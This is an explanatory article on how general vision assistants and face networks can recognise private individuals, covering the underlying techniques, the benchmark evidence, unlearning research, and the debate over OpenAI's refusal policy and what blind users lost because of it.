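# Facial recognition of private individuals by general vision assistants

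## What it means to identify a stranger from a face

A vision assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that accepts images and answers questions about them. OpenAI began rolling out one called GPT-4V to ChatGPT's paying customers in September 2023, and trained it to refuse to say who a person in a photograph is. Several other makers have since had their assistants refuse too. Private individuals have the most at stake. They are people with no public role, whom few strangers could name from their faces.

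"Facial recognition" is an imprecise term for what these assistants decline to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the term has no generally accepted definition. It compares two bills then before Congress: one would have included software that infers a person's emotions or associations from the face or body, while the other covered only systems that identify people and verify who they are. Separating these meanings helps clarify what a refusal prevents.

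### Five tasks, one photograph

Suppose a passenger on a train photographs the woman sitting opposite. He has never met her.

Software can first detect a woman's face in a picture, which means finding that there is one and where it is. A shop that only wants to count its visitors needs nothing more. Software can also describe her as about forty and smiling, with short grey hair and glasses. The Congressional Research Service calls this facial analysis and notes that vendors sometimes market it as facial recognition, although such a description fits thousands of women and so doesn't identify her. A description becomes a guess when the picture does not contain the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model's safety document, gives "what job does she have?" as an example and calls the result an ungrounded inference.

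Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, and the answer is yes or no. Suppose a passenger has a photograph of a woman and suspects that she sold him a bicycle online. He can verify this by comparing the photograph with the seller's profile picture. A border gate does the same with a traveller and a passport. Identification is the harder task of finding out who a face belongs to by comparing it with many known faces, without a candidate in mind.

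Anyone with a folder of named portraits could use verification to identify a stranger, by asking whether each portrait in turn shows the same person. This is a decent reason for GPT-4V to refuse verification as well as identification, as it does, even though verification looks harmless by comparison because the user must already have someone to compare the stranger with.

The last task, linking the name to an address, doesn't require the face. It can be done with a people-search site, which sells or shows addresses, telephone numbers and relatives for a given name. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition*, an article written in the week of GPT-4V's release, describes a woman who declines to give a man her number in a bar. He photographs her, finds her name with a face-search app, and turns up at her home or workplace the next day. The photograph gives him only her name,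 and he gets the rest from ordinary records, which could be used this way long before chatbots existed.

The Future of Privacy Forum (2018), a think tank, distinguishes these tasks by what the software keeps. It says that detection collects no personal information and characterisation creates no personal template, while verification and identification create and store one.

### From a face to a list of numbers

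The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face, may turn it upright, and shrinks it to a small square, often 112 pixels on a side. At that size, hairs and skin pores disappear. The extractor, a neural network, turns the square into a face embedding, which the National Academies call a template. This is a list of numbers computed so that pictures of the same person produce similar lists. The comparator takes two embeddings and returns a single score for how alike they are.

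The network learns to do this from labelled photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the simplest version, in which developers show the network pairs of pictures. They adjust its parameters to raise the similarity score when both pictures show the same person and to lower it when they show different people. With enough training, the network learns what tends to distinguish faces in general, so it can compare two pictures of the woman on the train even though it has never processed a picture of her before.

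A common score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The denominator divides this sum by the lists' lengths, so that only their directions affect the result. The result runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the two lists point the same way.

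In a simplified example with embeddings of three numbers each, far shorter than real ones, the photograph from the train might give (0.8, 0.6, 0), an old staff portrait of the same woman (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a portrait of somebody else (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three embeddings have length 1, so the denominator in the similarity formula is 1. The train photograph scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the staff portrait and 0.36 against the other person's portrait.

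Real embeddings are longer but still small. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face-recognition benchmark, evaluates a model that produces 512 numbers per face. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a camera surveillance system, says an embedding of that length takes about 2 kilobytes of memory. A million faces would therefore take about 2 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold.

The National Academies warn against reading a similarity score of 0.96 as a 96% chance that two faces belong to one person, because each developer chooses its own scale and no standard defines a strong score. A low score can mean two different people, or one person and a bad photograph. In *UFPR-PEs*, the scores of same-person and different-person pairs separate almost perfectly for sharp frontal faces, but overlap heavily when the faces are in profile, partly covered or low in resolution. A snapshot taken across a train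 carriage could easily have one of these problems.

### The gallery and the threshold

Identification requires a gallery, a stored set of faces to compare with a new one. Each entry links a face's embedding to other information, such as a name, a place or a web address, which makes the search useful. The system computes the new face's embedding, scores its similarity to each stored embedding and sorts the entries by score.

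Sorting a gallery by similarity always puts someone at the top. That is fine if the person is certain to be in the gallery, which *ScoreShield* (2026), a paper on the privacy of similarity scores, calls closed-set identification. The passenger on the train is running an open-set search, because the woman may not be in the gallery. If she isn't, the best-scoring face belongs to someone else, and the National Academies name this as the primary source of false matches. A system can guard against it with a match threshold, the similarity above which it reports two faces as the same person.

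Setting the threshold means choosing between false matches and missed matches. In an invented test of fifteen pairs of photographs, five pairs show the same person twice and score 0.81, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41. The other ten pairs show different people. The highest three of these score 0.52, 0.44 and 0.38, and the other seven score below 0.35.

| Threshold | Same-person pairs missed (of 5) | Different-person pairs reported as a match (of 10) |
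|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 0 |

The last column gives the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly reports as a match. It falls from 30% to 10% and then to zero. No threshold removes both kinds of error here, because one pair of strangers (0.52) scores higher than one genuine pair (0.41). Removing both would require a better photograph or a better network.

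The same trade-off between missed and false matches appears at full scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software behind face searches in Britain's Police National Database, using a gallery of about 180,000 images. In 3,513 searches the person was in the gallery, and with no threshold the software ranked the right face first in 3,510 of them. With a threshold of 0.9 it found only 91.9%, missing roughly 285, but it produced no matches in searches for people outside the gallery. When the threshold was 0.8 and the person was not in the gallery, the software returned a false match in 1.5% of searches for men, 3.8% of searches for women and 9.9% of searches for Black women. Most of the images were good photographs of cooperative volunteers, so the software would probably do worse with a picture taken on a train.

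People who run these systems often disagree about the right match threshold, or never change the default. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with people who had been arrested, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that the testers had left the threshold at its default of 80%, and that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. Amazon may be right, but a default that is wrong for the most dangerous use is still a poor one. Police investigators commonly use no threshold at all, and instead take a ranked list of candidates and leave the decision to a human reviewer.

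The false match rate measures errors in single comparisons, but the risk of misidentifying someone depends on the whole search. A search compares one face with many known faces in a gallery, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the gallery.

The two error rates also help show whether software that only describes faces is in effect recognising them, a question the five tasks left open. *Position* (2026), which argues that age-estimation models do not process biometric data, tests this by taking the numbers such a model computes for a face and trying to use them for verification. This seems a better test than going by what the vendor calls the product. If the numbers carry no information about identity, the only way to keep false matches rare is to reject nearly every pair, including genuine ones. The best recognition models, by contrast, miss fewer than 1% of genuine pairs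 while wrongly accepting one false pair in 10,000.

### An assistant is not a face-search engine

A face-search engine takes a photograph of a face and returns other pictures of that person and the pages they appear on. It combines an embedding network with a very large gallery. Clearview AI, which sells such a service to police forces, claimed to have 30 billion images in 2023 and has since claimed more than 70 billion. Kashmir Hill, the *New York Times* reporter who revealed Clearview's existence, told Understanding AI that recognition algorithms are now easy to get and that Clearview's database set it apart. One early source of its images was the payment app Venmo, which used to publish a live feed of payments by ordinary users, with their names and photographs.

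A vision assistant has no gallery of faces to search. When it names a face unaided, it relies on associations between faces and names learned in training and generates the name as it would any other word, so it has no source page to show the user. When a face search engine errs, it returns a real photograph of a look-alike, which the user can inspect. An assistant can get some details about a person right and others wrong. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of a model that correctly recognises someone as a chief executive but gives the wrong name, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*.

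A search engine can find the woman on the train as soon as its operator has indexed one portrait of her. But an assistant's weights don't change until its maker retrains it, and one portrait among billions of training images may not be enough for it to learn her face.

General models also seem to be worse than specialised face networks at comparing faces. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) gave openly available vision models pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The best model averaged 81.1% across six test sets, compared with 97.3% for a specialised face network and 50% for guessing. The study excluded commercial assistants because of licence terms on the photographs, and the models it tested were fairly small, so the gap may well be narrower for the strongest assistants of 2026.

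The contrast holds only for an assistant working alone. OpenAI tested GPT-4V in two settings, naming prominent celebrities and politicians from a single picture and picking out a person among several pictures given a reference image. In the second setting, the tester gives the model a small gallery, so it doesn't matter whether the person is famous. A reader commenting on the Understanding AI article proposes a law based on this difference. It would allow recognition when the user supplies the set of known faces, as with a family photo library, and forbid it when the app supplies them, except in police work under warrant. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, written before the public could give the model images, reported that GPT-4 could help in attempts to identify private individuals when someone supplied it with outside data. Tools make the difference less clear, because an assistant that can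 search the web always has access to outside data, and one connected to a face-search engine also has a gallery.

### Who counts as a private individual

The GPT-4V system card sorts the people in its tests into public figures, semi-private individuals and private individuals, but does not define the terms. OpenAI used collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress for the first group, and its own employees for the other two. Employees were a convenient but imperfect stand-in, because the staff of a prominent technology company probably have more photographs online labelled with their names than the average person does.

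A workable definition of a semi-private individual is a person known within a field, town or workplace who has some named photographs online. This definition combines a person's public role and exposure, which usually go together. A senator has plenty of both, and the woman on the train, as far as anyone knows, has little of either. People who have much of one but little of the other are harder to classify.

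Several hundred families know a local teacher's face and name, and her school's website shows both together. She is semi-private within the town, but to a fellow passenger on a train two hundred miles away she is a stranger who has done nothing to invite his attention. An assistant working from its weights alone most likely could not identify her. A face-search engine that has indexed the school's website could identify her from that one page, where the passenger would also learn where she works.

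Suppose a man slips on an icy pavement and appears in one viral video. Millions of people have seen his face, but he has no public role and most of those viewers could not name him. If his name never circulated, he remains a private individual with an unusually familiar face. If a newspaper named him, he has some of the exposure of a public figure without having chosen it, and he cannot undo it by going back to ordinary life. Whether he is identifiable depends on whether his name appears with his face somewhere that could be included in a training set or gallery, rather than on how many people watched the video.

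Neither case has a clear answer, and a company that wants its assistant to name senators but not teachers has to decide many similar cases. In *Person identification evaluations*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user complained that GPT-4V would not name even prominent people who had died. Another asked who would be responsible for deciding who counts as prominent, and concluded that the simplest safe rule was to identify nobody. Under that rule, nobody has to decide who is prominent, but the assistant also refuses to name very famous people, such as those pictured on banknotes.

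## How a general vision model comes to recognise faces

A vision assistant can learn to recognise faces even if nobody designs it to, because developers train these models on pictures paired with text, and some of that text includes the names of the people shown.

### Names come in with the captions

The simplest example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Unlike a chatbot, it takes a picture and a piece of text and scores how well they match. OpenAI trained it on about 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) explains that one network turns the picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for the text. In each training batch, the software adjusts both networks so that each picture's numbers move closer to those of its own caption and further from those of the other captions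 in the batch.

Suppose one training picture shows a mayor opening a bridge, with her name in the caption. A single training update loosely links her name to everything in the picture, including the ribbon and the river. If the data also includes captioned pictures of her at a school, at a football match and in a studio portrait, the surroundings change while her name and face recur. Her face is then the most reliable way to match these pictures to their captions, and nobody has to label it for the model to learn this.

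To name someone with CLIP, a user types a list of candidate captions, such as "a photo of" followed by each name. CLIP scores the picture against every caption and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_i = e^{\tau}\cos(a, b_i), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, the same measure that face networks use. It compares the picture's list of numbers *a* with the *i*-th caption's list *b<sub>i</sub>*. The factor *e<sup>τ</sup>* multiplies each cosine to give a score, which spreads the scores apart. In an invented example with three names, the cosines are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 and the factor is 20. The scores are then 6, 5 and 4, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities add up to 100% whoever is in the picture, so some name always comes first, as in a gallery search with no threshold.

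*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, tested whether the model could name the celebrities in about 8,000 photographs. Given 100 names to choose from, the best version of CLIP chose the right one for 59.2% of the pictures, compared with 1% for random guessing. With 1,000 names it got 43.3% right, and doubling the list to 2,000 lowered that only to 42.2%, which suggests that it had firmly learned most of the faces it got right.

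These scores were well below those of commercial products such as Google's celebrity recogniser, and the photographs over-represented people with lighter skin. Radford and colleagues still thought the result notable, because CLIP had learned the names from its general training data, without further training on faces. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reports the same test and notes how little work it takes. A user can create a new category by typing it, so someone who wants software for an unusual purpose may no longer need to collect labelled pictures first.

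Chatbots learn to link names to faces in much the same way. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design, in which a connector passes the output of an image network such as CLIP's to a language model. Names tied to faces in the image network can therefore reach the language model, which writes the answer. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to predict the next word in documents from a large collection of text and images. When a portrait is followed by a caption naming the person, that name is among the words the model is trained to predict.

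### How many named pictures it takes

Celebrities have thousands of captioned photographs online, so a model's success at recognising them is little guide to whether it would recognise a person who has three. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested how the number of photographs affects recognition. They took a public collection of 2.8 million captioned pictures, whose makers had replaced people's names with words such as "actor", added named photographs of 100 actors, and trained CLIP models on the result. Each actor appeared 75, 50, 25, 10 or 5 times, or once, depending on the model. Another 100 actors, absent from the data, served as a control group. The actors' fame couldn't help these models much because names had been replaced in the original captions, which makes the experiment more relevant to private individuals.

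To test a model, the researchers gave it up to 30 photographs of one actor and 1,000 possible names, and recorded the name it chose most often. They repeated this with 21 wordings of the caption and counted the actor as recognised if that name was correct for at least one wording. Actors with 75 pictures in the data were recognised more than 95% of the time, compared with about two in three actors with ten pictures and 24.9% of those with one. Fewer than 1.8% of the control group were counted as recognised.

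The same number of pictures of a person seems to have less effect in a larger training collection. Hintersdorf and colleagues also tested CLIP models that other developers had trained on 400 million pairs. With these models, people with 25 to 50 named pictures passed about three times in five, slightly less often than people with ten pictures in the small collection.

These percentages overstate what the passenger on the train could do. He has one snapshot instead of 30, and no list of names that is certain to include the right one. The test checks whether someone's pictures were in the training data, and whoever runs it must already know the person's name. Still, a quarter of the actors passed with only one captioned picture in the training data, so a woman with a single staff portrait online can't rule out that a model has learned her face.

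Today's assistants are also far more capable than these versions of CLIP. Radford and colleagues predicted in 2021 that models would need fewer pictures as they improved, because larger versions of CLIP named more celebrities. That result suggests such a trend but doesn't measure the number of pictures needed. Later evidence is mixed. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that larger models trained on the collection of 400 million pairs recognised more of the people with fewer than 300 pictures, but model size made no noticeable difference in the small collection. Their figures are more reliable as evidence that the number of named pictures matters than as an estimate of how many an assistant of 2026 would need.

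Testing a model on private people could itself violate their privacy, which is partly why Hintersdorf and colleagues chose celebrities. Most of the evidence about private individuals therefore comes from substitutes, such as rarely pictured actors, company employees and computer-generated faces.

### When the name comes from the scene

A caption is paired with the whole picture, so a model can link a name to something other than the face. Hintersdorf and colleagues mention earlier research that found a unit inside CLIP that responds to pictures of Jesus and also to crosses and crowns of thorns.

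Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mandela-Bench*, tested how often current models identify a famous person from the rest of a photograph when the face has been replaced. They put synthetic faces into 132 well-known photographs and asked 36 models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.8-Flash, who was in the picture. Some models still named the original person in up to 72.7% of answers. In a photograph of John F. Kennedy, for example, one model correctly answered that the new face wasn't Kennedy's when shown the face alone, but named Kennedy and classified the picture as authentic when shown the whole photograph.

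So a test that uses famous photographs can overstate how well a model recognises faces. But Kimi-K3, a model whose parameters anyone can download, does name famous people from their faces. Bao and colleagues included a person in their benchmark only if Kimi-K3 could name that person from a portrait without any scene.

Few private individuals appear in a photograph that a model has learned as a whole, so this shortcut will rarely name them correctly. But it could misidentify them. For example, the model might mistake a tourist posing at a famous lectern for a president.

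### Matching a face to a reference picture

A model doesn't need to have learned a person's name if the user supplies it. The passenger could upload a captioned portrait next to his own snapshot and ask whether both show the same woman.

OpenAI tested GPT-4V's ability to match a face to a reference picture. Its test with celebrities and politicians used single pictures, so it did not measure this ability. OpenAI's accuracy tests gave the model five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Employees stood in for private people, and matching is the more sensible test for them because the model had probably never learned most of their names.

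The benchmark by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested matching in more detail. Each of its main tests had 6,000 pairs of pictures, half of them showing the same person, and the 27 models had to answer yes or no to each pair. The best model was Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that averaged 81.1%, but how far it beat chance depended heavily on the kind of picture.

| Pairs of photographs | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | Specialised face network (%) |
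|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures from the web | 93.3 | 99.8 |
| Pictures in very different poses | 75.3 | 92.1 |
| Pictures taken up to 30 years apart | 66.0 | 98.3 |
| White people | 76.7 | 99.3 |
| Black people | 60.4 | 98.3 |

The model's average is higher than its score on the harder pairs, where it comes close to guessing. Nine of the 27 models averaged within one point of 50%. One of them, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, scored exactly 50% on all six main tests, the same score a program would get by always answering "yes".

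Larger models weren't reliably better. InternVL3 scored less than half a point higher with 38 billion parameters than with 8 billion, while Qwen2.5-VL scored six points lower with 32 billion than with 7 billion. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel also tested a specialised network trained on synthetic faces, which averaged 92.8%, well ahead of every general model. This suggests that much of the specialised networks' lead comes from being trained to compare faces, and less from having processed many real people.

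Newer models may do better, but perhaps mainly on faces they can name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to match a reference face to one of four options. Some faces belonged to celebrities the model could name, and others to invented people. An image generator produced new pictures of each person in different poses and lighting. All the faces were of East Asian men, so that a model couldn't find the match by sex or ethnicity. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly for 83.9% of the celebrities and 65.7% of the invented men, where guessing would get 25%.

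Shahgir and colleagues attribute this gap to a shortcut. When a model has a name for a face, it can match names instead of making the harder comparison between faces. When they compared the model's internal numbers for each face directly, instead of using its written answers, the scores rose to 92.8% for celebrities and 74.1% for invented men. The model therefore contained more information about both groups than it used in its answers.

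But the gap between the groups is about as wide in the internal numbers as in the answers, so for this model the invented men may simply have been harder to tell apart. The explanation fits the smallest Qwen3-VL model better, because its gap is 36 points in the answers and only 26 in the internal numbers. In a parallel test with abstract shapes, further training on the matching task helped more than teaching the model names for the shapes. A developer could therefore probably make a general model much better at comparing strangers, so relying on the present weakness as a protection would be unwise.

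Commercial assistants are harder to assess because they may decline to make comparisons they are able to make. *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalised assistants, includes GPT-4o's explanation of why it answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person from a labelled reference picture appeared in another image. According to this explanation, the answer is mostly due to safety training, though a bad angle or poor light may sometimes be the cause. That is plausible, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of how it works.

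### Names for faces it never learned

A model that has never learned a person's face can't name her except by luck. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) uses this reasoning to treat a correct name from CLIP as a sign that the person's data was in the training set. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested CLIP models on eight European actors who were missing from the collection of 400 million image-text pairs, and the models recognised none of them.

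CLIP still assigned a name to every photograph of those eight, because it divides all its probability among the names on the list. A chatbot can instead answer "I don't know", but it can also generate a false answer that reads just like a true one.

Ma and colleagues found something similar while preparing an experiment with 400 computer-generated faces, each assigned made-up personal details such as a name, an address, a health record and a criminal history. Before teaching any of these details to LLaVA-Phi, a small open model, they asked it questions about the fictional people. Its answers scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap in wording with the correct answers, but less than 0.1 out of 100 for correctness. Ma and colleagues think the wording overlapped because the model's answers had a similar format to the correct ones.

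An invented name is mostly harmless to the woman on the train, because it leads the passenger away from her. It is worse for the person who really has that name, especially if the passenger wanted to complain about someone or find the woman's home. He may not be able to tell from the answer's wording whether the model learned the name from captioned pictures or made it up.

### Removing a learned identity

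If a model has learned a private individual's face, she may want it removed. Retraining the model without her pictures would do this, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to remove learned information by altering the finished model, an approach they call unlearning.

Ma and colleagues invented 400 people to test methods for making a model forget private facts. They used fictitious people because nobody knows exactly what a large model has already learned about a real person. They wrote 20 questions and answers for each face and trained two open models on all 8,000. Then they tried to make the models forget 20 of the people and remember the other 380. They wanted to remove the private facts but leave the models able to describe the faces, because a user who uploads a picture has already seen the face in it.

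They compared four methods. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, adjusting the model so that the correct answers about the 20 people become less likely. Gradient difference does the same while continuing ordinary training on the people to be kept. If *L* is the training loss, which is high when a model gives the correct answers a low probability, the method minimises

$$-L(\text{forget}) + L(\text{keep})$$

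KL minimisation also reverses the training, but penalises any change in the model's predictions about the people to be kept. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer questions about the 20 people with a phrase such as "I cannot answer that".

The table gives the results for LLaVA-Phi. Usefulness combines its answers about the other people with its scores on general tests, and higher is better. "Details given" is the share of private keywords that still appear in answers about the 20 people. "Trace left" comes from a membership inference attack, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the words of an answer to detect whether the model still retains the private facts. The goal for the last two measures is to match a model that never learned about the 20 people.

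| Method | Usefulness | Details given | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the 20 people | 88.6 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 42.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 |
| Gradient difference | 61.6 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| KL minimisation | 78.2 | 41.2 | 42.1 |
| Preference optimisation | 64.5 | 6.9 | 64.2 |

Gradient ascent removes the facts but badly damages the model. It cut the usefulness of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, the larger model in the study, from 85.3 to 11.7. KL minimisation does much less damage to LLaVA-Phi but leaves much of the private information in place.

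Preference optimisation is the most relevant method to assistants that refuse to name people. A model trained this way reveals fewer details than one that never had them, which sometimes guesses correctly. Rewording the questions didn't make the trained model reveal more. But the method leaves by far the largest trace, so the training has taught the model to withhold the facts without removing them.

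A real request would be harder to carry out. It might concern only one person, and Ma and colleagues found that making a model forget 1% of the people was more difficult than making it forget 5%. The company may also no longer have the exact questions and answers used to teach the model about that person. When the researchers used general descriptions of each person instead, LLaVA-Phi stayed more useful, at 73.5, but the trace was 50.1.

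The benchmark also covers only facts that a model learned in a short, separate round of training. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't test what a model learns during its main training, which is where a captioned staff portrait would normally enter. It also doesn't test information that a user supplies in the conversation. Even perfect unlearning of this kind would leave the model able to compare faces, so a passenger with a named portrait of the woman could still ask whether she was the person in his photograph.

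## Why OpenAI made GPT-4V refuse to identify people

Some of the first people outside OpenAI to use GPT-4's image features were blind users of Be My Eyes, a Danish company's app that connects blind and low-vision people with sighted volunteers for help with tasks such as identifying a product or finding the way through an airport. According to *Be My Eyes*, OpenAI's page about the partnership, Be My Eyes used GPT-4 to develop a "Virtual Volunteer" that could do similar work. This became Be My AI, and its testers raised the most serious objection to OpenAI's policy on faces.

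### From the pilot to the launch

Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried Be My AI between March and early August 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI reports in GPT-4V's system card that testers found errors, such as a menu item that didn't exist, and that Be My Eyes warned them not to rely on the app to read prescriptions or cross the street. Testers also repeatedly asked to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

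For a while, the app gave blind users information about people's faces. Jonathan Mosen, a blind man in Wellington, New Zealand, came across a picture online with a caption about a blonde woman looking happy. The model added that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could ask it about her shoes. In July 2023, the *New York Times* reported that the app had stopped giving Mosen information about faces and now told him they were obscured for privacy reasons. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reprints the report.

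ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* later summarised the change as a decision to identify only public figures. This looks like a misreading, because the original report describes public figures as the people the model was mostly able to recognise and doesn't mention a decision to allow their identification.

In September David Redmond, a user of the app who wrote about it that month, and his colleagues found that it now rejected any picture containing a face, where before it had only blurred the face. Arguments broke out in Facebook groups, and some users blamed Be My Eyes. The company's statement *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), published on 18 September, attributed the blurring to OpenAI's engine and sided with the users. The next morning the company updated its privacy policy, and shortly afterwards the app was describing faces again. When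 Redmond asked what had happened, the chief executive confirmed only that the feature was working.

On 25 September, a week after that statement, OpenAI published the system card and announced image input for ChatGPT's paying customers.

### What the launch model refused

Suppose the passenger on the train had uploaded his photograph to ChatGPT that autumn. OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to refuse to say who the woman was or whether she was also in a second picture. It was also supposed to refuse questions about sensitive traits, such as her age or race, and about things the picture couldn't show, such as her personality.

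OpenAI called GPT-4V's refusals about people in general "fairly broad but imperfect", and wrote that it had added refusals for "most instances" of requests about sensitive traits. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused more than 98% of identification requests. Understanding AI noted at the launch that the public version declined to name even famous people.

OpenAI still allowed some questions about pictures with people in them. Its launch announcement, *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), mentions a user who wants help with a remote control while someone happens to be on the television screen. Blind testers had told the company that they valued conversations like this.

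It is hard to tell how many people wanted the model to name someone in an image. More than a thousand testers used it over three months before the launch, and OpenAI examined samples of the traffic from July and August. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for a general explanation or description of an image. That category included "who is this?" along with questions beginning with "what" and "where", and OpenAI did not report the "who" questions separately.

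### The reasons for refusing

In the launch announcement, OpenAI says it limited what ChatGPT can say about people because ChatGPT is not always accurate and because such systems should respect privacy. The system card also cites the law and the risk of bias. Warnings that strangers will use face recognition to track people down come mainly from outside commentators.

The privacy argument is that the woman on the train has not agreed to let anyone analyse her face. OpenAI says little about the harm it has in mind, and mentions privacy together with "the laws that govern" it. The newspaper report says more specifically that naming people could cause legal trouble in places such as Illinois and Europe, which require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint. ID Tech Wire adds that OpenAI and Microsoft were already facing a lawsuit under the Illinois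 law over biometric data collected from the internet for training.

Legal risk probably mattered a good deal. Be My Eyes wanted its users to have as much information as possible, but still said that identification raised "very complicated legal issues" that would take more time to resolve. Face descriptions returned just after a change in the privacy policy, which suggests that the September block was also partly about consent. However, Redmond describes the change as seemingly unrelated, and neither company explained it.

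Bias justifies refusing some of these requests better than others. OpenAI tested how accurately the model judged gender, race and age, and found similar accuracy across groups. It added refusals anyway, noting that even equally accurate guesses can cause harm depending on how people use them. Testers had also seen early versions produce stereotypes. When one asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her weight. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* pointed out that OpenAI had earlier found gender and age bias in CLIP.

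These findings are a good argument against guessing a stranger's race or character. They are less relevant to names, because a name is either right or wrong. Bias could still matter if a model gave wrong names more often for some groups than others, just as the British police software produced more false matches for Black women.

The model's confident errors could include names. OpenAI policy researcher Sandhini Agarwal told the *New York Times* that it might invent a name for "someone on the threshold of being famous". Such an error is more worrying than one about a celebrity, whose face many users could check for themselves. Blind users have the most difficulty checking an answer, and the model had already confidently described buttons that Mosen's remote control didn't have. However, the model can also make errors when describing medicines and menus, and for those OpenAI and Be My Eyes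 relied on warnings and on volunteers who could check an answer. The risk of error alone therefore doesn't explain why faces got stricter treatment.

Another reason was surveillance. Understanding AI argues that, until recently, people in public could assume strangers wouldn't learn who they were unless they chose to say. Large technology companies had taken this seriously for years, and letting GPT-4V name people would have broken with their practice. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said in 2011 that the company had built facial recognition and withheld it, and Facebook decided in 2021 to shut down its face recognition feature.

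But the 2023 model would have been of little use to a stalker. According to Agarwal, it could recognise Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but not the company's other employees, and it mostly recognised the kind of people who have a Wikipedia page. A man who photographed a woman in a bar would most likely have got no name or a wrong one. Refusing to compare two pictures probably protected her more than refusing to name her, because a model can attempt a comparison without having learned either face. OpenAI may also have wanted a rule that would still make sense for later, more capable models, though it did not give this as a reason.

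### What blind users lost

Mosen was disappointed because he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person. A sighted woman can recognise her neighbour across the street without asking his permission, and no law forbids it. A blind woman may need software to do the same, so a restriction on the software affects her but not a sighted person. The testers in the pilot made the same argument about appearance. They wanted what a sighted person learns, in OpenAI's words, "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror".

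The losses to blind users were often ordinary. Be My Eyes listed checking one's own appearance and enjoying family photographs and social media, and said missing descriptions widened cultural gaps that blind people wanted to close. One tester thanked the company for descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. Redmond had come across people who were moved by hearing for the first time what their children looked like.

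Redmond compares the dispute to a taxi driver who doesn't want a dog in his car. Society has long accepted that a blind passenger's right to travel with a guide dog overrides the driver's objection. He asks whether the right to an accurate description of a face should likewise override the wishes of people who don't want software to analyse their faces, and says that nobody has decided yet. The comparison works fairly well for descriptions, which tell the user little more than any bystander could see, but less well for names, because someone can use a name to find a person's home long after the encounter.

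Be My Eyes made clear that it was asking for descriptions, not identification. This made its case easier to accept but left out something many blind people want. *A Multimodal Assistive System for Helping Visually Impaired in Social Interactions* (2017) cites earlier research in which the names of the people around them were among blind people's highest-scoring needs in company, along with how many people were present, where each one was and which way each was facing. It also cites a study in which 14 visually impaired participants discussed a future wearable device and wanted its features to include identifying a specific face nearby.

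People who lose part of their sight later in life give similar answers. In *Impacts of impaired face perception on social interactions and quality of life*, 71% of the interviewed patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that damages central vision, said they would use software that spoke the names of people around them. The study also notes that a spoken name can drown out the person approaching and does not convey their expression or where they are looking. Saying in an interview that one would try a device is weaker evidence than continuing to use it.

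Some people with good eyesight could benefit too, such as those with face blindness, or prosopagnosia, who have difficulty recognising faces, sometimes even those of people they know well. The review *Face Blindness in Children and Current Interventions* finds that training can help some children with the condition but may not help all. It also describes wearable devices that give cues during face recognition, although these mostly help in the moment without addressing rehabilitation.

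*Domain-Specific Cognitive Prosthesis for Face Memory and Recognition* tested such an aid on one patient with a poor memory for faces. With the device, the patient's accuracy in a test with the faces of acquaintances rose from 74.3% to 94.3%, and the test took about half as long. Six healthy volunteers became slower with the device, and their accuracy fell from 92.4% to 80.5%, though with so few people this drop could be due to chance. After four weeks of use, the patient scored 100% without the device, which is encouraging, but familiarity with the test may explain some of the improvement. Results from one patient also can't show how well the aid would work for others.

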